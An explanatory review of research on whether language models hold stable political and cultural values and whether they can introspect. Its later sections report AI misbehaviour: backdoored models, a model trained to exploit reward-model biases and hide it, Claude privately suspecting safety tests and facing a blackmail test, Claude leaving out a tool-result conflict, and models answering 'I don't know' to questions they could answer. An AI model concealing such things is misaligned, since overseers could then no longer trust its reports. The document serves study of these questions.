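People who use chatbots rarely ask them to pick one of four options, but the Political Compass Test requires this and has no neutral option. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found 12 earlier papers that had given the test to language models, ten of which used prompts designed to make the model choose. When Röttger and colleagues left out the instruction to choose, four of their ten models never gave a valid answer, and the most compliant model gave one for about three quarters of the statements. They examined 100 of the invalid responses. In 95, the model stressed that it couldn't express an opinion, and in 63 it gave arguments for both sides.

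To get answers anyway, they told the model in one prompt to pick an option "or I will lose my job". With that prompt, they tested ten wordings of the question on GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B. GPT-3.5 agreed that "sex outside marriage is usually immoral" when asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when asked for its "view". It contradicted itself like this on 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral did so on 14. For each model, the two most different results were further apart on the compass than the test's website placed Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020.

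The researchers then asked the same two models to take a clear stance in, for example, a blog post or a podcast. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 statements when it chose from a list but mostly disagreed with them in its own text, and Mistral did the same with 23. No statement changed in the other direction, which suggests that much of the change came from the format. The models may tend to agree when picking from a list, or to disagree when writing an opinion piece. Either habit would move them on the compass regardless of their political views.

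Newer models' multiple-choice answers still don't reliably match their written ones. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, scored both kinds of answer on the same political issues for seven open-weight models. The two scores correlated at 0.58 and fell on the same side of the issue in 70.6% of cases.

The result also depends on how researchers read off the model's choice. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Wang and others, which found that the probabilities of the first token may not match the answer a model goes on to write. For example, a model that normally begins with "My answer is" would hardly ever start with "A" or "B", so the probabilities of those first tokens may not show which option it would choose.

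Ahnert and colleagues asked ten models to predict how particular Americans and Germans had answered political surveys, and compared eight ways of getting the models' answers. They changed the order and labels of the options and measured how well the answers agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, agreement was 0.27 when the researchers used the first token's probabilities, 0.74 when software restricted the output to valid options, and 0.76 when the model wrote freely and then classified its own text. Part of the instability in earlier surveys of models may therefore come from reading the first token. However, this study measured only the stability of predictions about other people.

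### Political scores that move without political text

In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the factors that can change a model's score, using four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Temperature and other sampling settings had little effect, but the wording of the prompt often had a strong one.

They also fine-tuned each model separately on eight datasets, four political and four non-political, producing 2,693 completed tests across all the variations. Both kinds of text changed the scores about equally often. For Mistral, every dataset caused statistically significant shifts in both the economic and the social score. For Llama 3, all four non-political datasets shifted the social score, compared with three of the four political ones. Results were similar on a second questionnaire, 8 Values.

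Reading text unrelated to politics wouldn't normally change a person's politics, so the test probably picks up other effects of fine-tuning, such as a stronger tendency to choose "Strongly agree". But this comparison only counts how many datasets caused a significant shift, so political text might still have moved the scores further or in a more predictable direction.

### Does a model have a culture?

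Some researchers give a model surveys to find out which country's values it shares. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested three assumptions behind this work, using five models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The first assumption is that a model's values stay the same when only the presentation of a question changes. Khan and colleagues tested this with 180 questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They reversed the order of the answer scale, or asked for the text of an option instead of its number. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

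They got similar results with a less direct test, in which a model compared two versions of a job applicant's cover letter, for example one with an individualist tone and one with a collectivist tone. Asking the model to give reasons before its rating had an effect of 0.77 on its preference between long-term and short-term orientation, but only 0.015 on power distance (acceptance of hierarchy). Some of the measured preferences were therefore much more stable than others.

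The second assumption is that a model which matches a culture on a few issues will match it on the rest. Khan and colleagues had the models answer a 24-question survey, which measures six cultural dimensions, as people from 65 countries would. They grouped the countries by their scores on some of the dimensions and checked how closely the groups matched those based on all six. With only one or two dimensions, the match was close to chance. The same was true of real survey data from those countries, so this is a reason to distrust short questionnaires in general. It doesn't show that models are less coherent than people.

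The third assumption is that a prompt can make a model answer like people from a given country. With an existing prompt for this purpose, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from people's answers as one country's answers were from another's. A prompt optimised with examples of real answers reduced the ratio to 1.94. So people in another country were still a better guide to a country's answers than a model told to imitate that country. The ratio may be somewhat inflated, because a population's answers average out towards the middle of the scale, while a single model answer can be at either end.

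Even a good match on average can be misleading. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) gave four models 143 questions based on the World Values Survey and treated each conversation as one respondent. When a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters reasoned first and sampled its answers, its mean squared difference from American averages was 0.022, compared with 0.009 between Americans and Britons. When it used the same reasoning prompt but always chose the most likely token, the difference rose to 0.188, well above the 0.069 between Germany and Iran.

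Libovický then looked at how answers to different questions were correlated. People who want religion to play a stronger role in society, for example, may be more likely to say that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický calculated the correlation between every pair of questions, across people and across a model's conversations, and measured the distance between the resulting tables. The distance between any two of the countries was between 0.64 and 0.95. In the setup that best matched the American averages, Mistral came close to the average American on each question, but its table was 1.62 from the Americans' and its answers were more strongly correlated than theirs. Its conversations taken together therefore did not resemble a population of Americans.

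### Fitting utilities to choices

The strongest case for coherent values in models rests on their choices between outcomes, not on whether they match anyone's survey answers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, which included "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". The models had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers asked about each pair in both orders and combined the answers.

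They then looked for numbers that would explain the choices. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability that the model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ turns a number into a probability between 0 and 1, with Φ(0) = 0.5. Suppose a parrot has an average utility of 1, a bicycle has 0, and both have a variance of 0.25. The fraction is 1/0.71, or about 1.41, so the model should prefer the parrot 92% of the time. If it also prefers a piano to the parrot 92% of the time, and the piano has the same variance, the piano's utility is 2. The formula then predicts that the model will choose the piano over the bicycle 99.8% of the time, even if nobody has asked it to compare them. If such predictions are usually right, the choices fit a single ranking.

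The predictions became more accurate as models became larger. Larger models were also less likely to have circular preferences, such as preferring the piano to the parrot, the parrot to the bicycle and the bicycle to the piano. Random choices would make a quarter of all sets of three circular, but in the largest models fewer than 1% were. Linear probes could also predict an outcome's utility from the activations, and were more accurate in larger models.

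Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models have value systems "in a meaningful sense". Their finding that models' choices are coherent is well supported. Zhou and Ackerman repeated the procedure on seven newer models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), and the fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fit. But a coherent ranking doesn't have to express values, just as a hospital formula's consistent risk scores don't express beliefs.

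### Ten lives for one

The most striking results in *Utility Engineering* concern human lives. For each country, the researchers fitted a curve to the utility of saving N people:

U(N) = a ln N + b

Setting the curves for two countries equal gives an exchange rate between lives in those countries. The rate calculated from GPT-4o's answers is about ten American lives to one Japanese life.

These rates can magnify small differences. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate is e^(Δb/a), where Δb is the difference between their values of b. If Δb is 0.69, the rate is 2 to 1 when a is 1, but 10 to 1 when a is 0.3. A model with only a modest preference between countries can therefore have an extreme exchange rate if its choices depend weakly on the number of lives. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) similarly argues that a ranking without circles doesn't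 establish coherent dollar amounts.

Khan and colleagues challenged the finding more directly. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries on two scales. On a four-point scale with no middle option, it favoured some countries over others, as in the original study. On a five-point scale with a "No preference" option, it chose that option for 100% of the pairs.

The original pattern could still be meaningful despite the neutral answers. Mazeika and colleagues had already pointed out that GPT-4o may deny favouring any country if asked outright, and post-training could easily have taught it to do so. Word-association tests likewise find stereotypes in models that give neutral answers to direct questions. But GPT-4o expressed an unequal valuation of lives only when it had no way to decline, so the exchange rate is poor evidence of an opinion it would offer or act on in other circumstances.

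Zhou and Ackerman tested whether fitted utilities affect what a model does. They asked models to write essays, grant abstracts and technical incident reports, and to translate from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome was near the top of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and near the bottom in the other. Three other language models compared the two entries without knowing which outcome each was written for.

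| What the prompts compared | Share of wins |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Urging the model to do well against no urging | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator against "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

Each row gives the share of wins for the first version named, and 50% would mean no difference. The utilities made no detectable difference in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. The other three rows show that the models could have written better or worse and that the judges would have noticed.

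This is good evidence against the idea that the models want the outcomes they rank highly and work towards them, but it doesn't show that the rankings have no effect. Mazeika and colleagues found that when asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Zhou and Ackerman also cite a study in which a model's preferences matched its advice about donations but had mixed or no effects on its task performance. The rankings seem to predict what a model recommends much better than how hard it tries.

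### A consistent direction

Individual answers are unstable, but their overall political direction varies less. When Röttger and colleagues tried ten versions of the wording, GPT-3.5 and Mistral moved a long way across the political compass but stayed in the left-libertarian quarter every time. David Rozado found in 2024 that the direction of models' political leanings was also consistent across different tests, according to *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025). Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities for 150 US policy proposals and found that most of the models clustered together, which the researchers consider consistent with earlier reports of a left-leaning bias.

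Most of this evidence comes from forced choices, so it could partly reflect a shared habit in answering them. Tests with ordinary writing tasks help check for this. One from 2026, IssueBench, uses realistic requests for writing help and still finds persistent biases, according to Bernardelle and colleagues. The biases vary by issue, so a single position on a left–right scale would leave out much of the pattern.

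A user's choice of words can also change which side a model takes. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tested ten models on contentious topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, asking the same policy questions in terms that different sides prefer, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". In open-weight models, changing only these terms reversed the side the model took in 16.9% of pairs. The figure was 4.2% for the three closed models, but it varied greatly between them. In multiple-choice answers, GPT-6 Luna changed sides in 20.9% of pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in less than 1%.

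On a five-point scale, the two sets of terms produced answers 0.74 points apart on average. Questions built on opposing assumptions, such as that immigration strains public services or that it helps the economy, produced answers 1.14 points apart. Some of this difference is reasonable, since the terms carry different implications and a model may be responding to an assumption in the question. That doesn't explain the results of a third test, in which the question stayed the same and only a description of the user changed. The gap between answers to liberal and conservative users ranged from 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. The user's race, gender, age and education had little effect.

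### Where a stable answer comes from

Suppose that every time a researcher runs the test, a model disagrees that the rich are too highly taxed. At least four things could make the answer stable, and the researcher can't tell them apart by repeating the same prompt.

The text a model learned from may contain more arguments for taxing the rich than against. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that larger models have similar utilities because their training text overlaps. They didn't isolate this cause, and the companies that train these models also use similar post-training methods. A base model is the natural place to look for the influence of text alone, but the base models that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested gave hardly any consistent answers once the effect of option order was removed. This may be because their training text contains every side of most arguments, or because they are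 bad at multiple choice. Asking a base model to continue the first lines of many different essays on tax would be a better test.

Post-training can also produce the answer, or a refusal to give one. Santurkar and colleagues found different political leanings in base models and models trained on human feedback, though the models they compared differed in other ways too. In a controlled experiment on self-image rather than politics, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026, *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*) fine-tuned ten models on about 340 short reactions to everyday events such as a late bus, all written from one point of view, such as that of someone who feels incapable. The models then chose replies expressing that view 14 to 24 percentage points more often, even on kinds of question that the training hadn't included.

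This training also affected behaviour, whereas the preferences that Zhou and Ackerman measured did not. Models trained to say they were incapable answered "I don't know" to factual questions about three to six times as often as models trained to say they were capable, even though both could answer those questions correctly. A pattern that post-training puts into the weights can thus have wide effects, whether or not we call it a belief.

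The answer could instead belong to a persona set up by the prompt. Before any of this training, switching between ordinary system prompts, such as "You are a helpful assistant," changed the self-image that six of Wu and colleagues' ten models chose most often. After training, the new self-image kept 44% to 88% of its original strength under other system prompts. In a study of political answers, Bernardelle and colleagues gave seven models 200,000 short descriptions of people to play. Adding an explicitly right-wing, authoritarian label to the descriptions moved every model's answers in that direction. A left-wing, libertarian label moved the largest models' answers as intended, but three of the four smallest models moved to the right on economics.

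Finally, the format alone may produce the answer. If "Disagree" is the second option, a model that always picks the second option will disagree with the statement about tax every time and appear to have a firm opinion. A researcher can check for this by reordering the options, adding a neutral one, and reversing the statement to "The rich are not taxed highly enough". A model that really leans towards higher taxes should agree with the reversed statement.

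Checks like these can remove the effects of format and of a particular prompt. The effects of training text and post-training are harder to separate because both change the weights, and researchers can compare a model before and after post-training only if the developer has released both versions. The distinction may not matter much to someone asking what the finished model will do. Röttger and colleagues recommend testing models on the tasks people give them and limiting the conclusions to those tasks. For example, a researcher could establish that a model argues for higher taxes on the rich in response to nine out of ten wordings of a request for an opinion piece. To call that an opinion, the researcher would also need to find the same leaning when a user asks for help drafting a city's budget without having mentioned politics.

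## Can a model tell us what is inside it?

A user can also ask a model where its views came from. Jonathan Cook's *Anthropic’s Claude AI confesses it’s been trained to protect Israel* (2026), a commentary from December, describes one such exchange. John Menadue, a former Australian diplomat, asked Claude to summarise a report on media coverage of Gaza by Francesca Albanese, a United Nations special rapporteur. According to Cook, Claude attacked Albanese's character instead. When Menadue questioned this, Claude replied, "I am trained on vast quantities of Western media and US government framing," and called its bias structural.

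The headline calls this a confession. Cook warns readers not to take it for honesty or self-reflection, but then writes that Claude "admits" the skew in its training text. The slip is easy to make because Claude's explanation sounds informed. The explanation is also a weaker claim than the headline, because it was about the mix of text Claude had learned from and included no claim that anyone had set out to make Claude protect a country.

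Whether Claude treated Albanese unfairly is a political dispute that Claude's explanation can't settle. Claude could also have produced that explanation without drawing on anything in its weights that reflects how Anthropic trained it. Menadue's complaint had already suggested that the fault was bias, and models' political answers shift when only the description of the user changes. Many published articles say that language models learn mostly from English-language web text, so Claude could have written the same paragraph about another company's model. Post-training may also have taught Claude to accept criticism, if the people or systems scoring its responses preferred apologies to arguments.

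Another user could test this by complaining that Claude had been too kind to Albanese. If Claude explained just as fluently that its training text leans towards academics and human rights organisations, it would be fitting its explanation to the complaint. Researchers could also ask OLMo, a model whose training text is public, to describe the mix of sources in that text, and then check the answer. There is some reason to expect poor results, since training does not record how much text came from each source.

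### What introspection requires

Claude's explanation could be true without being introspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025), a study from Anthropic, requires an introspective description to be accurate and to depend on the internal state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model that correctly calls itself a transformer may just have learned the sentence in post-training.

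The influence must also stay inside the model. If a model keeps mentioning the sea and then writes that it seems preoccupied with the sea, it could have inferred this from its own text. Finally, the model must represent that it is in a state before describing that state. Suppose a researcher stimulates neurons that make the word "love" more likely, and the model completes "I am thinking about" with "love". The model may not have represented its state at all before producing the word. Lindsey acknowledges that the experiments give only indirect evidence on this last requirement.

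In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues count a process as introspection only if it reveals an internal state more reliably than any method available to a third party using the same amount of computation or less. They tested models' reasoning about their own temperature setting, which controls how random the output is. A model that has just written a wild sentence might correctly say that its temperature is high, but any other model could guess this from the sentence.

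No one has changed Claude's training text to see whether its account of its bias would change. Activations are much easier to change, and most introspection experiments change those instead.

### Injecting a concept

Lindsey used steering to put a known concept into a model's activations and then asked the model whether it noticed anything. In one example, the concept was text in capital letters, and the steering vector was Claude's activations on a prompt in capitals minus its activations on a control prompt. In a new prompt, Lindsey told Claude that researchers might inject thoughts and asked whether it detected one. The injection lasted from just before the question to the end of the reply.

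Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it noticed what appeared to be an injected thought related to loudness or shouting. When nothing was injected, it replied that it detected no such thought.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly identified the concept about 20% of the time when it was injected at the best strength and layer, roughly two thirds of the way through the network. Other models did so less often. The released versions of Claude gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%.

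Claude reported the injection before writing anything about shouting, so it couldn't have inferred the concept from its own output. However, only its detection of the injection and its name for the concept are verified. Its added remark that the thought felt "overly intense" may be embellishment.

In another experiment, which didn't ask the model to introspect, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply as if the model had written it. In the next turn, the model called the word an accident. But when Lindsey also injected a vector for "bread" into the activations before that reply, the model accepted the word as intended. This suggests that the model uses its earlier activations, as well as the text, to judge whether a reply was its own.

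Larger tests on open models found higher detection rates, but these aren't comparable with the 20% for Claude, which counted only cases where the model also named the concept correctly. 商傳媒's *AI 模型察覺研究者植入概念 科學界探究「自我反思」能力* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a study in which Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald injected 821 concepts. Qwen3-235B detected up to 53.9% of the injections and Llama 3.1 405B detected 31.7%. Neither model reported an injection when there was none.

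### Other explanations for a "yes"

An injection disturbs the whole computation, so it might make a model more likely to say yes to any question. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) tested this by making the same injections while asking questions such as "Is the Moon made of green cheese?" If the model is detecting the injection, its score for "yes" should rise a lot on the question about injected thoughts and hardly at all on the one about the Moon. If the injection only makes "yes" more likely in general, both scores should rise equally.

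The test has to compare scores, because the answers alone can be misleading. In this invented example, the score is the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no".

| Question | Score before | Score after | Probability of "yes" after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you detect an injected thought? | −6 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Is the Moon made of green cheese? | −9 | −2 | 0.12 |

The injection adds 7 to both scores, so the model has detected nothing. Yet the model now usually reports an injected thought, still gives the right answer about the Moon, and almost never reports one when there is no injection. A good detection rate with almost no false alarms therefore can't rule out this explanation.

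*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* found that stronger injections made small open models more biased towards "yes" but no more sensitive to the injection. It acknowledges that large models may not have this problem, and Claude Opus 4 is much larger than the models in *IFT*. *Introspection or entropy?*, a forum post, applies a similar control and concludes that current open models don't meet its conditions for introspection.

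Stopping the injection before the model answers weakens the push. *Latent Introspection* (2026) did this with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, so that only the activations from the earlier part of the conversation carried a trace of the concept. The model answered that nothing had been injected, although its activations contained a signal of the injection. When the prompt gave accurate information about how a model might introspect, the detection rate rose from 0.3% to about 40%. A denial is therefore weak evidence that a model has no access to the injection.

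Post-training probably explains some of these denials. Lindsey found that some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in such exercises, and that versions trained to avoid refusals did better. But post-training also seems to help. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* that detection was strongest when models wrote as their usual assistant persona, and concluded that it is largely post-training that elicits this ability.

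Even if a model detects something real, it may not be detecting a change inside itself. Steering a model towards cats makes it predict text about cats, so it assigns a lower probability to an ordinary prompt about the weather. The model could then report an anomaly because the prompt is improbable. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Lederman and Mahowald investigated this possibility, which they call probability matching.

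In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) compared injections with unusual changes to the input. Models couldn't reliably tell the two apart, which suggests that they detect anomalies in general. A model may therefore respond to its own processing and correctly report that something is wrong, without having any information about whether the cause was an injected vector or a strange prompt.

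Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models learn from examples in the prompt to predict labels computed from their own activations. Classifiers that could see only the input text predicted the labels just as well. The models may therefore have succeeded by reading the text, as an outsider could.

Naming the injected concept has a simpler explanation than detecting the injection, because a model steered towards bread tends to mention bread whatever the question. It will therefore sometimes give the right name without having identified anything. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites Lederman and Mahowald's evidence that detection and naming use separate mechanisms, and that models which correctly detect an injection often make up an answer about which concept was injected.

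In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reran the existing experiments on a wide range of models and tried to explain the results without appealing to introspection. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can account for much of the apparent introspection. There are no definitive answers yet, partly because the most promising models belong to companies that don't let outsiders change their activations. Shiller argues that researchers inside those companies now have to show that their models are different. That seems right, since the best results from Claude haven't yet been published with all the controls that undermined the results from smaller models.

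Even a model that could introspect could probably access only part of its computation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude's developers can identify a small set of internal representations that a model can put into words and use flexibly, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing. A model's report on itself would leave out most of that automatic processing, even if the report were honest and careful.

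### Describing a trained tendency

Concept injection tests what a model can report about its activations during one conversation, but Claude's reply to Menadue was about training, which changes the weights. *Tell me about yourself* (Betley, Bao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can describe a tendency they learned in training when nothing in the training data describes it.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on multiple-choice decisions in which the answer was always the riskier option. The training examples never used words such as "risky" or "bold". When the researchers then asked the model about its attitude to risk, without any examples in the prompt, it described itself as a risk-taker. Models trained on cautious choices described themselves as cautious. In another experiment, a model trained to write insecure code said that its code was insecure.

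Here the self-description does depend on the weights. Both models got the same question, so the difference in their answers had to come from training. But fine-tuning might simply strengthen one direction in the activations that makes the model both choose risky options and call itself bold, just as someone playing a gambler would do both. The model would not need access to its weights or a record of its training to give this answer.

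The descriptions were also incomplete. Some of the models had a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a certain trigger is in the prompt. These models could sometimes identify that they had a backdoor, but by default they couldn't output the trigger.

These results make it more plausible that Claude could describe a real slant in its answers. They give less support to its account of where the slant came from, because a model can call itself bold without identifying the text that made it so. Betley and colleagues also compared models with different training and used neutral questions, whereas Menadue questioned only one model, after telling it what was wrong.

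### A wrong account of a simple sum

A model's account of how it reached an answer can be wrong even when the answer is right. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One group of components estimated the size of the sum, and another used the 6 and the 9 to work out that the last digit was 5. If the estimate is between 88 and 97, for example, the only number in that range ending in 5 is 95.

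When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. Nothing the researchers traced looked like carrying. Claude had learned to add and had separately learned how people explain addition, and it answered the question with that explanation.

Nobody reading the exchange could have spotted the mistake, because the method is valid and gives 95. Claude's explanation of its political bias might be wrong in the same way. It describes a process that could produce biased answers, but users can't see whether that process produced the answer they got.

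### Turning an activation into text

Researchers can avoid asking the model for an account by translating its activations directly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method that Anthropic used while testing Claude Opus 4.6. It trains two more language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives one activation h in place of a token's embedding and writes a short text z about it. The reconstructor reads only that text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average squared distance

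error = ‖h − ĥ‖²

where ĥ is the rebuilt activation. The reconstructor learns from its mistakes in the ordinary way, while the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for texts that lead to a smaller error.

Simple copies of the model wrote nonsense, because they had never met an activation where a token's embedding should be. The researchers therefore first trained the two models on summaries of the text that had produced each activation. They measured success by the fraction of variance explained:

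FVE = 1 − average error / average squared distance of h from the mean activation

If activations are typically a squared distance of 0.5 from the mean and the rebuilt ones are typically a squared distance of 0.15 from the originals, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. Always guessing the mean would score 0. The summaries alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and full training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

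### What reconstruction guarantees

A good reconstruction guarantees that the text contains a lot of information about the activation in a form the reconstructor can use, but not that the text is true or even readable. In principle, the two models could end up using a private code in which "cheese" stands for a pattern unrelated to cheese. The text could also be a copy of the original prompt, from which the reconstructor could recompute the activation.

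Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the texts contained a private code by rewording them, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) fell only slightly, so most of the useful information was in the texts' ordinary meaning. Copying from the prompt is only a partial problem, because the texts have fewer than 500 tokens and the training prompts were longer.

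A bigger problem is that the verbalizer's output often contained false claims about the prompt, and more training didn't make them less common. For a passage about Korean historical records, the output had the right theme but named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Removing a true claim from the output usually harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify which individual claims were true. Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more reliable.

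These checks work for claims about the prompt, which anyone can read, but there is no such record of what the model is planning. So the researchers tested a claim about planning by editing the verbalizer's text. Before Claude wrote the second line of the couplet about a carrot, that text suggested that Claude was planning to end the line with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered Claude with the difference between the two outputs. When the steering was strong enough, Claude stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and the most common endings became "mouse" and "house". The steering worked only about half the time, but it shows that the text captured something that influenced the rhyme.

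In another arithmetic case, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to work out a sum with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The verbalizer's texts suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before using the tool, and a separate method that traces the influence of internal features supported this.

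### How this differs from asking

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons not to rely on asking Claude, after a conversation, whether it suspected a safety test. The question lets the model process the whole conversation again and connect clues that it hadn't connected at the time. This method also depends on the model answering honestly. The verbalizer receives only one activation, so it has less to draw new conclusions from, and its reward depends on reconstruction, not on making the model look good.

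It also doesn't require a question. When the researchers trained other models to answer specific questions about activations, simply rewording the questions changed the scores by up to 10%, and the models sometimes made up confident but false accounts based on the question. Menadue's exchange has the same weakness, because the user's complaint suggested what the answer should be.

The researchers tested the method on 16 sets of evaluations. In ten of them, the verbalizer's texts indicated that Claude suspected a test in more than 5% of conversations. In seven of those ten, Claude never wrote that it suspected one. The method also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations. Steering Claude towards or away from suspicion moved the measurements in the expected direction. But the percentages don't measure how strongly Claude believed it was being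 tested, and in a test that tempted Claude to commit blackmail, the method found less suspicion than Claude had openly expressed.

The verbalizer is itself a language model, so it can add information from its own weights that wasn't in the activation. In one experiment, researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study, then taught it to exploit the biases the study described and to hide that it was doing so. The verbalizer sometimes named the study, although the text used to train the verbalizer never mentioned the study. But the verbalizer had started as a copy of the altered model, so its own weights already contained information about the study. The result helps an investigator find out what the model learned, but it doesn't show that the name was in the activation.

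In one case, the researchers could check an explanation against the training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language, and the verbalizer's texts suggested that Claude had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language wasn't English. The researchers suspected a fault in the fine-tuning examples and found prompts that had been translated into English while their responses remained in the original language. Menadue had no similar way to check what Claude told him about its training.
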